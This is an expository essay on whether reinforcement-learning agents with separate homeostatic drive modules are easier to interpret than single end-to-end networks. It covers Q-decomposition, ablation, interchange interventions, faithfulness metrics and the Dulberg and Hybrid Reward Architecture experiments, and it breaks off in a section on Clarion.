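# Are agents with separate drive modules easier to interpret than end-to-end neural policies?

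## Two ways to build an agent that wants things

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue a goal. Many agents have several goals at once. A delivery robot, for example, must carry parcels, keep its battery charged and avoid collisions. A designer can give each goal its own component, which rates the possible actions for that goal alone, and then combine the ratings. Alternatively, the designer can train a single neural network on the whole task, in which case training determines whether and how the network represents each goal.

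Interpretability is the effort to understand what such systems have learned and why they behave as they do. Many people expect the design with separate components to be easier to understand because its motives are separate and named. To judge whether they are right, we need a concrete agent and some vocabulary.

### An animal with four needs

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a simulated animal that lives on a small grid. It has four internal levels, which we can call food, water, salt and warmth, though the simulation treats them all alike. Each level has a set point of 5, at which the animal needs no more of that resource. The levels start at 0.5 and drain by 0.004 per step, so a full store would last 1,250 steps. Each resource lies in a patch around its own location on the grid. At every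 step the animal moves one cell up, down, left or right and absorbs whatever the new cell holds. The patches never run out, but an animal that stays at the water will gradually run out of food.

Biologists call the upkeep of internal levels homeostasis. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines a need as a gap between an internal level and its set point, and a drive as what links that gap to behaviour. A formula can turn the gap into a number that grows as the level moves away from its set point. This kind of agent "wants" water only in this sense.

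The animal learns by reinforcement learning, which means it improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. It bases each choice on the state, which consists of forty numbers: the amounts of the four resources in each cell of the three-by-three block around it, and its four internal levels. An action is one of the four moves, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state. The reward arrives after each move and equals the amount by which the drive has just fallen, so drinking while short of water earns a positive reward and drinking past the set point earns a negative one.

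Rewards alone make a poor guide, because most moves across the grid earn almost nothing and matter only for where they lead. For this reason many agents learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s, a\right]$$

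Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r_0, r_1, r_2$ the rewards at successive steps, and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they come. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a column of three cells with a reward of 1 just below the bottom one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. With $\gamma = 0$, only the final move has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, every move is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the reward eventually, so the values no longer show which way to go. Dulberg and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes their agent short-sighted, since a reward ten steps later counts for about a thousandth as much as an immediate one.

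The agent learns these values from its own experience. After each move, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best move in the new state, then shifts its old estimate part of the way towards the result. It usually takes the move with the highest Q-value, but occasionally makes a random move to explore.

### One network or four

In the first design, a single network receives the forty numbers and outputs four Q-values, one per move. Its reward combines the gaps in all four levels. This is an end-to-end policy, meaning that the network is trained as a whole to turn observations into actions, with no part assigned to a goal in advance.

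The alternative uses four smaller networks. All of them receive the same forty numbers, but each network's reward depends on only one level. The water network earns reward when water moves closer to 5, regardless of what happens to food. Each network is a drive module, a separate part of the agent that values actions for a single need. Since the animal has only one body, something must turn the four sets of preferences into one move. This step is called arbitration. Dulberg and colleagues use a very simple rule, adding up the four Q-values for each move and taking the move with the largest sum.

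Suppose food lies towards the top left of the grid, water towards the top right, salt towards the bottom left and warmth towards the bottom right, and that the animal is short of water above all. The modules might then produce values like these (the numbers are invented):

| Move | Food | Water | Salt | Warmth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Down | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
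| Left | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Right | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The animal goes up. No module rates that move highest, but it leads towards food and water at once. Anyone who can see the table can see this too. The row of four numbers behind a move is a decomposed value, a Q-value kept as a list with one entry per drive. The single network offers one number per move and no list. (Its numbers need not match the last column either, because it learns from a different reward.)

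Each agent has about 1.09 million parameters. The single network has 1,024 units per hidden layer, and each module has 500. A follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), calls the modules "subagents" and the single-network design "monolithic". Both papers compare how well the agents maintain their levels, which is separate from how easily a person can follow what the agents are doing.

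### Inside a network

The units in those layers are artificial neurons. A neuron holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and in the networks used here replaces any negative result with zero:

$$a_i = \max\left(0, \sum_j w_{ij} a_j + b_i\right)$$

A neuron might have two inputs, the animal's water level (weight −2) and the amount of water in the cell to its right (weight 1), and a bias of 1. If the level is 1 and the cell holds 3, the activation is −2 + 3 + 1 = 2. If the level is 5 and the cell still holds 3, the sum is −10 + 3 + 1 = −6 and the activation is 0. So the neuron is active when the animal's water level is low and there is water to its right, and a positive weight from the neuron to the output for "right" would raise the value of that move.

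Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the forty numbers, the output layer holds the Q-values, and the hidden layers do the calculations in between. Training sets the weights and biases, rather than a person writing them by hand. A neuron as tidy as the one above would be rare. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026), in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch*, use neurons labelled "paw" and "fur" to explain how a network might recognise a dog, then warn that this is a caricature. A real network finds patterns in its data without being told what to look for, and people recognise some of these patterns as features afterwards.

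In a drive module, the label "water" applies to the module's reward and its four outputs. The hundreds of neurons in between are unlabeled, like those of the single network.

### Separate wiring and separate work

"Modular" can describe how a network is wired or what its parts do. A network has structural modularity when connections are dense within groups of units and sparse between them. It has functional modularity when different parts perform different jobs, which can be shown by altering a part and seeing what changes. Researchers measure the two separately. For instance, *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes one score from the connection weights and another from correlations in activity.

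A set-up from Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, helps show how a network can have separate parts without each part having a separate function. Two groups of 100 neurons each receive an image of a different handwritten digit. If both digits are even or both are odd, the network must report the first digit; otherwise, the second. Each group could specialise in its own digit, since it needs only one bit of information from the other group, whether that group's digit is odd or even.

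If every neuron connects to all the others in its group, with 10,000 connections per group and 1,000 in each direction between the groups, the wiring is ten times as dense within groups as between them. A diagram would show two clear modules. But 1,000 connections can carry far more than one bit. Enough information can cross for both groups to work on both digits, and a training process that scores only the final answer does not penalize this. The network would then be modular in structure but not in function, and damage to the left group might spoil the recognition of either digit.

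A network can also have functional modules without structural ones. If every neuron is connected to every other, the wiring diagram shows no modules. But if the signals that cross between the left and right halves are too weak to change what the receiving neurons do, damage to the left half will still impair only the handling of the left digit. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) describes the relationship between structural and functional modules as unclear. It adds that distinct functions often have to share information, and that a strict structural boundary may get in the way when they do.

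The four drive modules of the simulated animal are an extreme case of structural modularity because they have no connections to each other before their outputs are summed. The designer guarantees this separation, but what each module learns to compute depends on its reward and on what it encounters in training.

### Neurons with several meanings

Neurons in a network are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the network harder to interpret. In the animal's network, for example, one neuron might be active both when salt is low and when there is food to the left. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, adds the condition that changing a polysemantic neuron's activation must affect behaviour connected with each of the concepts.

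One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, a layer of two neurons might have to register three conditions. Low water produces the activations (1, 0), low food produces (0, 1) and low salt produces (0.7, 0.7). Plotted on a graph, these are three arrows pointing in different directions, so a later layer can tell them apart. But the first neuron is now active for both low water and low salt, so its activation alone doesn't show which is low. And when water and food run low together, the activations come to (1, 1), which looks like a severe shortage of salt. The scheme works well only if such coincidences are rare. A layer with hundreds of neurons has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another, which makes the confusion milder.

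Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why they occur. Barez and colleagues point out that a neuron can also become polysemantic in a network that has more neurons than it needs.

### Probing, steering and ablation

If single neurons are hard to interpret, researchers can study patterns of activation across a whole layer. One way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations. For the animal, researchers could record a hidden layer's activations over several thousand steps, label each record by whether water was below 2, and train the probe to predict the label.

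A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network acts on it, because later layers may ignore it. In this example, the water level is one of the forty inputs, so some trace of it would probably survive in the first hidden layer even if it had no effect on any move. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that tends to accompany the concept, or by fitting noise. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned marks and see how much worse it does.

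Steering directly tests whether a direction in the network's activations influences behaviour, by changing activations along that direction while the network runs. For example, one could average the hidden activations over moments when the animal's water is low, then subtract the average over moments when its water is at the set point. If adding this difference to the activations of a well-watered animal makes it head for the water, the direction influences its choice of move. The direction may also influence other things, and the change in behaviour does not show how the network normally produces that behaviour.

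Ablation means switching a part off, for example by setting its activations to zero or to their average. One could set the water module's four outputs to zero to see whether only control of the water level gets worse. If behaviour gets worse, the part was necessary for it under those conditions. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because another part may hold the same information and make up for the loss.

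### What a person might want from it

Barez and colleagues say such methods are meant to evaluate, predict and control behaviour. For the simulated animal, these aims amount to fairly ordinary requests.

A person may want to predict the animal's behaviour, such as which way it will go from a spot it has never visited, with water at 1 and food at 2. Watching its past behaviour helps as long as the new situation resembles the old ones. In other situations, it would be useful to know what the choice depends on.

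If the animal stays at the food patch until its water runs out, something has gone wrong. It might not register its water level, or it might register the level but undervalue the moves that lead to water. It might also value those moves correctly but give too much weight to food. These faults look the same from outside, but each needs a different repair.

The person may also disagree with the animal's goals. If the right level for salt turns out to be 3 instead of 5, someone has to find whatever in the agent makes it seek 5 and change that without changing the levels it seeks for food, water and warmth.

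In the agent with four modules, the obvious place to start on each of these requests is the part labelled "water" or "salt". The single network has no such part, though probing, steering and ablation may find something that plays the same role. But a label only shows what the designer intended, and a direction in a hidden layer is only a candidate until someone tests it. To decide whether agents with separate drive modules are easier to interpret than end-to-end policies, we therefore need to know whether the modules do what they were designed to do and whether the agent's behaviour depends on them.

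## What makes an explanation faithful, and the argument from modularity

Suppose water lies towards the top right of the screen and warmth towards the bottom right. The simulated animal moves right, and a caption reads "heading for water". The caption is convincing because the move does bring the animal closer to water, but the animal may have moved right because of the warmth module's values.

A faithful explanation reports how the system actually reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can be either one without the other. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a system in which one model learns to act and a second learns to explain the strategy by imitating human players' explanations. The second model's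 explanations may sound right because they imitate human ones, but its training doesn't require them to match how the first model chooses its actions.

Even a useful explanation may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights the words in a text that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. The program highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. People also cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

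Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the system leaves something out, so it will fail on some input. It is more useful to know for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to rely on. For example, the animal's captions might be reliable when only one level is low but unreliable when two are.

### Accurate labels and modules that matter

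In an agent built from modules, much of the explanation comes from the modules' labels. A label can mislead if it describes the module's output poorly (low label accuracy) or if the rest of the system doesn't act on that output (no causal use).

An agent might have a module labelled "thirst" that outputs a single number, which a later network combines with the numbers from other modules to pick a move. The label is accurate if the number always equals the gap between the water level and its set point. Even then, if the later network also receives the water level directly from the sensors, it could learn during training to use that reading and ignore the module. The agent would still drink when the number is high, but the number would have no effect on its drinking, so editing the module would not make the agent drink less.

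In another version, the later network relies heavily on the number and sends the agent to the water whenever the number is high, but the module computes the distance to the nearest wall. During training the water always lay along a wall, so an agent far from the walls had usually gone a long time without a drink, and distance was a good enough substitute for thirst. As a result, an agent in the middle of the grid will go to drink even if it has just drunk, while a thirsty agent next to a dry stretch of wall will stay where it is.

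Mislabelled modules also occur in practice. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) found them among modules trained only on a final answer.

### Testing a part by changing it

Ablation, or switching a part off, tests for causal use. In the earlier table of invented values for the four-module animal, setting the water column to zero lowers the total for "up" from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises the total for "left" from 0.3 to 0.5. The animal then goes left instead of up, so the water module affected that move.

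Ablation can also show how specialised a part is. Barez and colleagues define specificity as the effect of a change on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested (ignoring signs). If removing the water module worsens control of water by 40 points and control of food, salt and warmth by 5, 3 and 2 points, its specificity for water is 40/50, or 0.8. A module whose removal hurt all four equally would score 0.25. They recommend comparing the damage with the damage from removing random components of the same size.

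A false label can pass this test. If a module labeled "thirst" actually computes distance to the wall, removing it can still stop the agent from going to the water, just as removing a real thirst module would.

A more revealing test is to record a part's activations while the system handles one input, then insert them while it handles another. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this an interchange intervention and illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers at a particular location and then adds the third. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the activations at that location, and inserts them into a run on 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9 and the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An unchanged output of 6 would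 suggest that the network does not use the location, and 15 would suggest that the location holds the sum of all three numbers.

For the "thirst" module, one could record its number in a parched agent beside a dry stretch of wall, then insert it into a fully watered agent in the middle of the grid. The result depends on what the module does:

| What the module outputs | Watered agent before the swap | After the swap |
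|---|---|---|
| Thirst, and the agent uses it | Ignores the water | Heads for the water |
| Thirst, but the agent does not use it | Ignores the water | Ignores the water |
| Distance to the wall, and the agent uses it | Heads for the water | Ignores the water |

One successful swap could be luck. Causal abstraction makes the stricter demand that a simple model predict the result of every such swap. For the adding network, the condition is

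$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a, a'$$

Here $C$ is the simple model and $N$ the network. Both process the input $a$, but the variable $S$ in the model and the location $L$ in the network take the values they would have on another input, $a'$. If each of the three numbers is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs to check.

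Few trained networks are likely to pass perfectly, so *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses accuracy on swaps to measure how closely a simple model fits. This suits the idea that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Geiger and colleagues applied swaps to two networks that judge how sentences relate logically, for example that "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT, which got 88% of the test items right, partly followed the step-by-step logical procedure that had generated the answers. An older type of network, which got 46% right, showed no sign of following it.

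Before swapping anything, researchers must decide how the network's activations translate into the simple model's variables, and they often search for the translation that works best. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They also reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights, which could not do the task. A high score is therefore informative only if the researchers have limited the permitted translations, for instance to linear ones.

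This gives modular agents an advantage. The designer decides before training that the "thirst" module's output should stand for thirst, so a tester doesn't have to search for a translation and risk creating a match in the process. The advantage applies only to the output, because the module's hidden layers are as easy to over-interpret as those of any other network.

### Scoring explanations by prediction

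Another approach is to ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried this with language models that explain their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and give its reasons. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

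$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain, and Acc is the accuracy of the predictions. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, NSG is 0.1/0.3, or about 33%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5–15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

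*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) describes a similar test, covering 41 scenarios, in which an evaluator uses an explanation to predict a model's behaviour in new states. The explanation determines which predictions the evaluator tests, so a few obvious statements can score well. For example, "The animal drinks when it stands on water" is accurate but leaves out nearly everything of interest. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately.

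Researchers have also begun to test the measures of faithfulness. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses edited models to construct pairs of explanations, one faithful and one not, and counts how often a measure scores the faithful one higher. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), different measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. A claim about a drive module is therefore safer if both swaps and predictions support it.

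### Designs meant to be interpretable from the start

An explanation can predict a system's outputs well and still misdescribe how the system produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of software that estimates whether someone will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal history but not race. Since both correlate with race in the data, a second model that uses race could reproduce most of its estimates. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then fit most of the outputs but be false, because the software doesn't use race.

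Rudin argues that every separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases, because one that was right in every case could replace the box. If an explanation model agrees with the box 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of its explanations to distrust. Rudin recommends using models that people can follow directly, so that the calculation itself is the explanation. COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, requires more than 130 factors. A model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. Rudin calls it a myth that more accurate models must always be less interpretable, particularly when the data consist of meaningful features.

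The four-module animal only partly meets this standard. The four values behind a move are the ones the agent adds up, so no second model is needed to estimate them. But each value comes from a network that is itself a black box. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism many language networks use to weight different words. Some researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on their faithfulness.

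Lipton objects that people use the word "interpretable" for several properties. One is simulatability, meaning that a person could work through the whole model in a reasonable time. Another is decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Both depend on a model's size and detail as well as its type, so a very long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton concludes that any claim about interpretability needs a specific definition.

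Neither version of the animal is simulatable by these definitions, since each has over a million parameters. The modular version is decomposable into four parts but no further. The argument for it must therefore be that this one level of decomposition is useful even though the parts are opaque.

### The argument in four premises

Modularity can be useful. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its workings independently. Their example is a model trained on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict the risk of death. It adds up separate contributions from single features and pairs of features. When researchers inspected the contribution from asthma, they found that it lowered the predicted risk. Asthmatic patients in the data had died less often, but only because hospitals had treated them aggressively.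 A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given these patients lower priority. Because the researchers could examine the contribution from asthma alone, they found the error and could correct it.

The argument that agents with drive modules are easier to interpret promises the same benefit for motives. It rests on four premises:

1. Separate parts do separate work.
2. Each part does what its label says.
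3. The parts combine simply enough to account for the action.
4. A person who sees the parts can predict or correct the agent.

The pneumonia model's design largely guarantees the first three. Its asthma term receives only asthma as input, so it cannot also respond to blood pressure, and the model simply adds the terms together. The animal's water module, by contrast, receives all forty inputs, and only its reward is specific to water.

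Low specificity would count against the premise that separate parts do separate work. Redundancy would too, for example if the agent controls its water level just as well without the water module because another module does the same job. Researchers have to interpret such experiments carefully because the modules share a body. An agent without a water module will spend its time in different places, which changes its food level even if the food module works as before. It therefore helps to compare the remaining modules' outputs in identical states, as well as the agent's overall success.

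Refuting a label requires a situation in which the quantity it names stops varying with the quantities that usually accompany it. If the "thirst" output then follows distance to the wall rather than the need for water, the label is wrong. Ordinary operation may never produce such a situation, so even long agreement between the output and its label is weak evidence that the label is right.

The premise about combination fails if someone who knows every module's output cannot work out why the agent acted. When the agent adds the modules' values for each action and picks the action with the largest total, anyone can check the choice with arithmetic. But a trained arbitration network with its own hidden layers might turn the same module outputs into different moves in different places. The premise also fails if the agent ignores a module, because that module's output is then not part of the reason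 for the action.

Testing the last premise requires experiments with people, and asking them whether they like an explanation is not enough. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), users rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but these explanations did not clearly help them predict the model's behaviour. LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simpler model, did help them do so for models that used tabular data. For agents, the premise would fail if people who saw the modules were no better at predicting or repairing the agent than people who saw only its behaviour. To show that modular agents are easier to interpret than end-to-end policies, a study would also need a group that could use probes and steering on an end-to-end policy.

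People could do well in such a study even if a label were false. After watching the agent for a while, they might predict its moves quite well from a number marked "thirst" that actually measured distance to the wall. Their predictions would go wrong once someone moved the water from the wall to the middle of the grid.

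## How explicit drive modules are built

An agent with several needs can make only one move at a time, so its designer must decide where to combine the needs. The designer can combine them in the reward, before the agent learns anything; in the action values, as in the four-module animal; or in the choice of a goal, which the agent then pursues for a while. This decision determines which labelled parts remain in the finished agent.

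### Combining needs in the reward

The animal's reward comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They treat an animal's internal levels as a point in a space with one dimension per need, and define the drive as a distance from the set point:

$$D(H) = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\right)^{1/m}$$

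Here $H$ is the list of $N$ internal levels, $h_i$ is one level and $h_i^*$ is its set point. The exponents $n$ and $m$ control how steeply the drive grows as the gaps between levels and set points widen. With $n = m = 2$, the drive is the straight-line distance from the levels to their set points. The paper gives $n = m = 1$ for this case, but with those values the drive is the sum of the gaps. The reward for a step is the fall in drive, $r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

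Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, provided that it discounts the future. They worked in continuous time, but with separate steps the reason fits on one line:

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t = D(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D(H_t)$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive, $D(H_0)$, so it can increase its total reward only by keeping its drive lower along the way. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the intermediate drives cancel out, and the total reward depends only on the starting and final drives. The agent could then come close to dying of thirst without losing any total reward, as long as it drank enough afterwards.

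An agent with this reward can learn to act before any need arises. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and animals that receive a cue before each daily injection gradually learn to counteract the drop. When experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to counteract the drop. The agent's drive at the moment of the cue can't explain this response by itself, because its temperature is still normal and the response serves to prevent a later drop.

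In some agents, the drive is an explicit formula outside the policy. The agent in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) has a drive function, but a single network chooses its actions. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) contrasts its design with the modular one of Dulberg and colleagues, and uses one agent for two resources because the aim is to mimic an autonomous animal. The mobile robot in *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (2023) uses its drive values explicitly while it learns. Afterwards it reacts to its situation, and the drives affect its choices only through what it has learned. An observer could see how large each need is, but not how much each contributed to a particular move.

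### Keeping a value for each need

The designer has to keep the needs separate for longer to make those contributions visible. In 2003 Russell and Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, which the four-module animal uses. Each reward has its own learner, and an arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values. If each learner passed on only its highest-valued action, the arbitrator would miss compromises such as the animal's move up.

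Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) built a network on the same principle in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*. In their simpler test, an agent on a ten-by-ten grid collects five fruits placed at random among ten possible spots. The network has 110 inputs, for the agent's position and the presence of fruit at each spot, and a hidden layer of 250 neurons. The hidden layer feeds ten "heads", each a small group of outputs that gives four Q-values. A last layer adds up their Q-values with fixed weights.

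They trained this network in two ways. In ordinary training, only the final sums had to match the total reward. In the hybrid version, each head had to match the reward from one fruit spot. The hybrid version learned much better, although both networks had the same structure. Its heads could also be given labels such as "value of the fruit at spot 3". Those labels would not be justified in the other network, even though a wiring diagram would show the same ten parts, because nothing in ordinary training makes a head specialise in a particular spot.

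Even the hybrid heads are not drive modules in the strict sense, because they share a hidden layer, and damage to one neuron in that layer could alter all ten heads. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which each head received only the agent's position and whether its own fruit was present. A head with those inputs cannot respond to anything else, just as the asthma term in the pneumonia model responds only to asthma. This change improved the hybrid agent further but made the ordinarily trained one worse.

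The larger test was the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The agent learned close to 1,800 value functions, each estimating how readily it could reach one location. To value an object, it multiplied the estimate for the object's location by a weight, such as 10 for a pellet or −1,000 for a ghost. A person can therefore look up separately how reachable an object is and how much it matters. The agent averaged 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player.

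Some of its heads did not represent needs. One supplied random values during the first 50 steps so that games would differ, and another favoured actions that the agent had seldom tried. In a further experiment, a third head stored any sequence of moves that had completed a level without the loss of a life, then gave those moves such high values that the agent had to repeat them. With this head, the agent reached the game's maximum score of 999,990. While the agent repeats a stored sequence, the pellet and ghost values can still be read, but they no longer affect its moves.

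The heads' values also need careful interpretation when the heads compete. Van Seijen and colleagues train each head as if the agent will take that head's best action at every later step. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes a later method that assumes the agent will take the action with the highest total value. Under the first method, a head's value can include reward that the agent will never collect. A large value from one head can also outweigh the rest.

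### Four modules against one network

Dulberg and colleagues compared their four-module agent with a single network of equal size to test whether separate modules help an agent look after itself. Each agent started in the centre of the grid and ran continuously for 30,000 steps, so it had to learn while its levels drained. They chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it worked best for the single network, and used the same value for the modules.

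They first varied how much the agents explored at random. Both kinds of agent began by making only random moves, and the share of random moves then fell to 1% over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000 steps. The single network kept its levels closer to their set points when this period was longer. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks, or better, even when the period was only one step.

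Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module pursues its own goal, it also provides exploration for the others. When the food module's values prevail, the animal goes to places that the water module would not have chosen, and the water module learns from the visit.

They next tested how the agents coped with a disturbance. Halfway through the run, they fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value no network had encountered. They repeated this with 50 agents of each kind. The modular agents kept the other three levels steady, while the single networks' control of them got worse and did not clearly recover.

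The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, found that modular agents had the same advantages in exploration and in changing environments, and that they also performed well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes these results partly to exploration that emerges among the modules and partly to more efficient representation.

These results are all about performance. In the 2022 experiments, nobody tried to predict or explain a move, or checked whether a module's output matched its label.

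The module labels are also less reliable than they look in the diagram, because every module received the whole input and could benefit from using all of it. The water patch fades so quickly that five cells from its centre the amount of water is about four millionths of its peak. In the food corner, the water module would therefore get almost no information from the water readings. It could instead use the food readings to infer where the animal was and, since the patches never move, which way the water lay. A module that had learned to do this would work well until someone moved the food, and might then send the animal the wrong way for water. Dulberg and colleagues did not test for such shortcuts, but nothing in their reward discourages them.

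### The same mouthful, two different rewards

The drive formula also complicates the comparison, because it gives a module and the single network different rewards for the same event. Dulberg and colleagues used $n = 4$ and $m = 2$. A module has only one gap, so its drive is the square root of that gap to the fourth power, which is the gap squared. The single network's drive is the square root of the sum of all four gaps, each raised to the fourth power.

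Suppose food and water are both at 3, with set points of 5, and all other levels are at their set points. Each gap is 2, so the single network's drive is $\sqrt{2^4 + 2^4} = \sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$. If the animal eats and food rises to 4, the drive falls to $\sqrt{1^4 + 2^4} = \sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, so the reward is about 1.53. In the modular agent, the food module's drive falls from $2^2 = 4$ to $1^2 = 1$, so its reward is 3, and the other modules get no reward.

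The difference depends on the state of the other needs, as these further cases calculated from the same formulas show (any level not mentioned is at its set point, and the small drain at each step is left out):

| What happens | Single network's reward | Reward of the module concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Food rises from 3 to 4 while water is at 3 | 1.53 | 3 |
| Food rises from 3 to 4 while water is at 0 | 0.30 | 3 |
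| Water rises from 0 to 1 while food is at 3 | 8.83 | 9 |
| Food rises from 3 to 4 while water is at 3 and salt is fixed at 20 | 0.03 | 3 |

When water is at 0 and food at 3, the single network earns about thirty times as much reward for a unit of water as for a unit of food. In the modular agent, the ratio is three to one. The single network therefore has a much stronger incentive to deal with the worst shortage first.

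The two formulas can rank the same two states differently. When an animal has food at 2 and water at 5, the single network's drive is 9, and the modules' drives also add up to 9. When both are at 2.5, the single network's drive falls to about 8.84, while the modules' total rises to 12.5. A lower drive is better, so the single network does slightly better with two moderate shortages, and the modular agent does better with a single larger one. The agents therefore differ in their objectives as well as their networks, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

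This matters most for the disturbance, which fixes one level at 20. That leaves a gap of 15, and $15^4$ is 50,625. Dulberg and colleagues note that the fixed level earns no reward because it never changes. But if it stayed inside the square root, as their formula implies, it also reduced the single network's reward for every other improvement. The meal that earned 1.53 before would earn 0.03, while the food module would still earn 3. The single network may have failed to recover because its reward had almost disappeared, rather than because it lacked modules.

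A fairer comparison would use a single network whose reward is the sum of the four modules' rewards. That network would earn 3 for the meal in every case, so any remaining difference would have to come from how the agents learn and combine values. Van Seijen and colleagues' fruit experiment meets this condition, since the rewards for the ten spots add up to the total. The 2023 follow-up again trained its monolithic agents on a single aggregate measure of success, so the same doubt applies unless that aggregate equals the sum of the subagents' rewards.

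The same doubt applies to interpretability. If people found the modular animal's moves easier to explain, that might be partly because its objective was simpler, with each need counting independently of the others.

### Drives that choose goals

A designer can also let the drives compete over what to pursue and leave the individual moves to another part of the agent. Ron Sun's Clarion, a computer model of the human mind as a set of interacting subsystems, works this way. *Motivational Representations within a Computational Cognitive Architecture* distinguishes Clarion's implicit drives from the explicit goals that arise from them as the agent deals with its situation. Some drives are bodily, such as those for food and water, and others are social, such as those for fairness and honour. The agent can also acquire new drives based on these.

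Clarion calculates the strength of a drive roughly as follows:

$$\text{strength} = \text{gain} \times \text{stimulus} \times \text{deficit} + \text{baseline}$$

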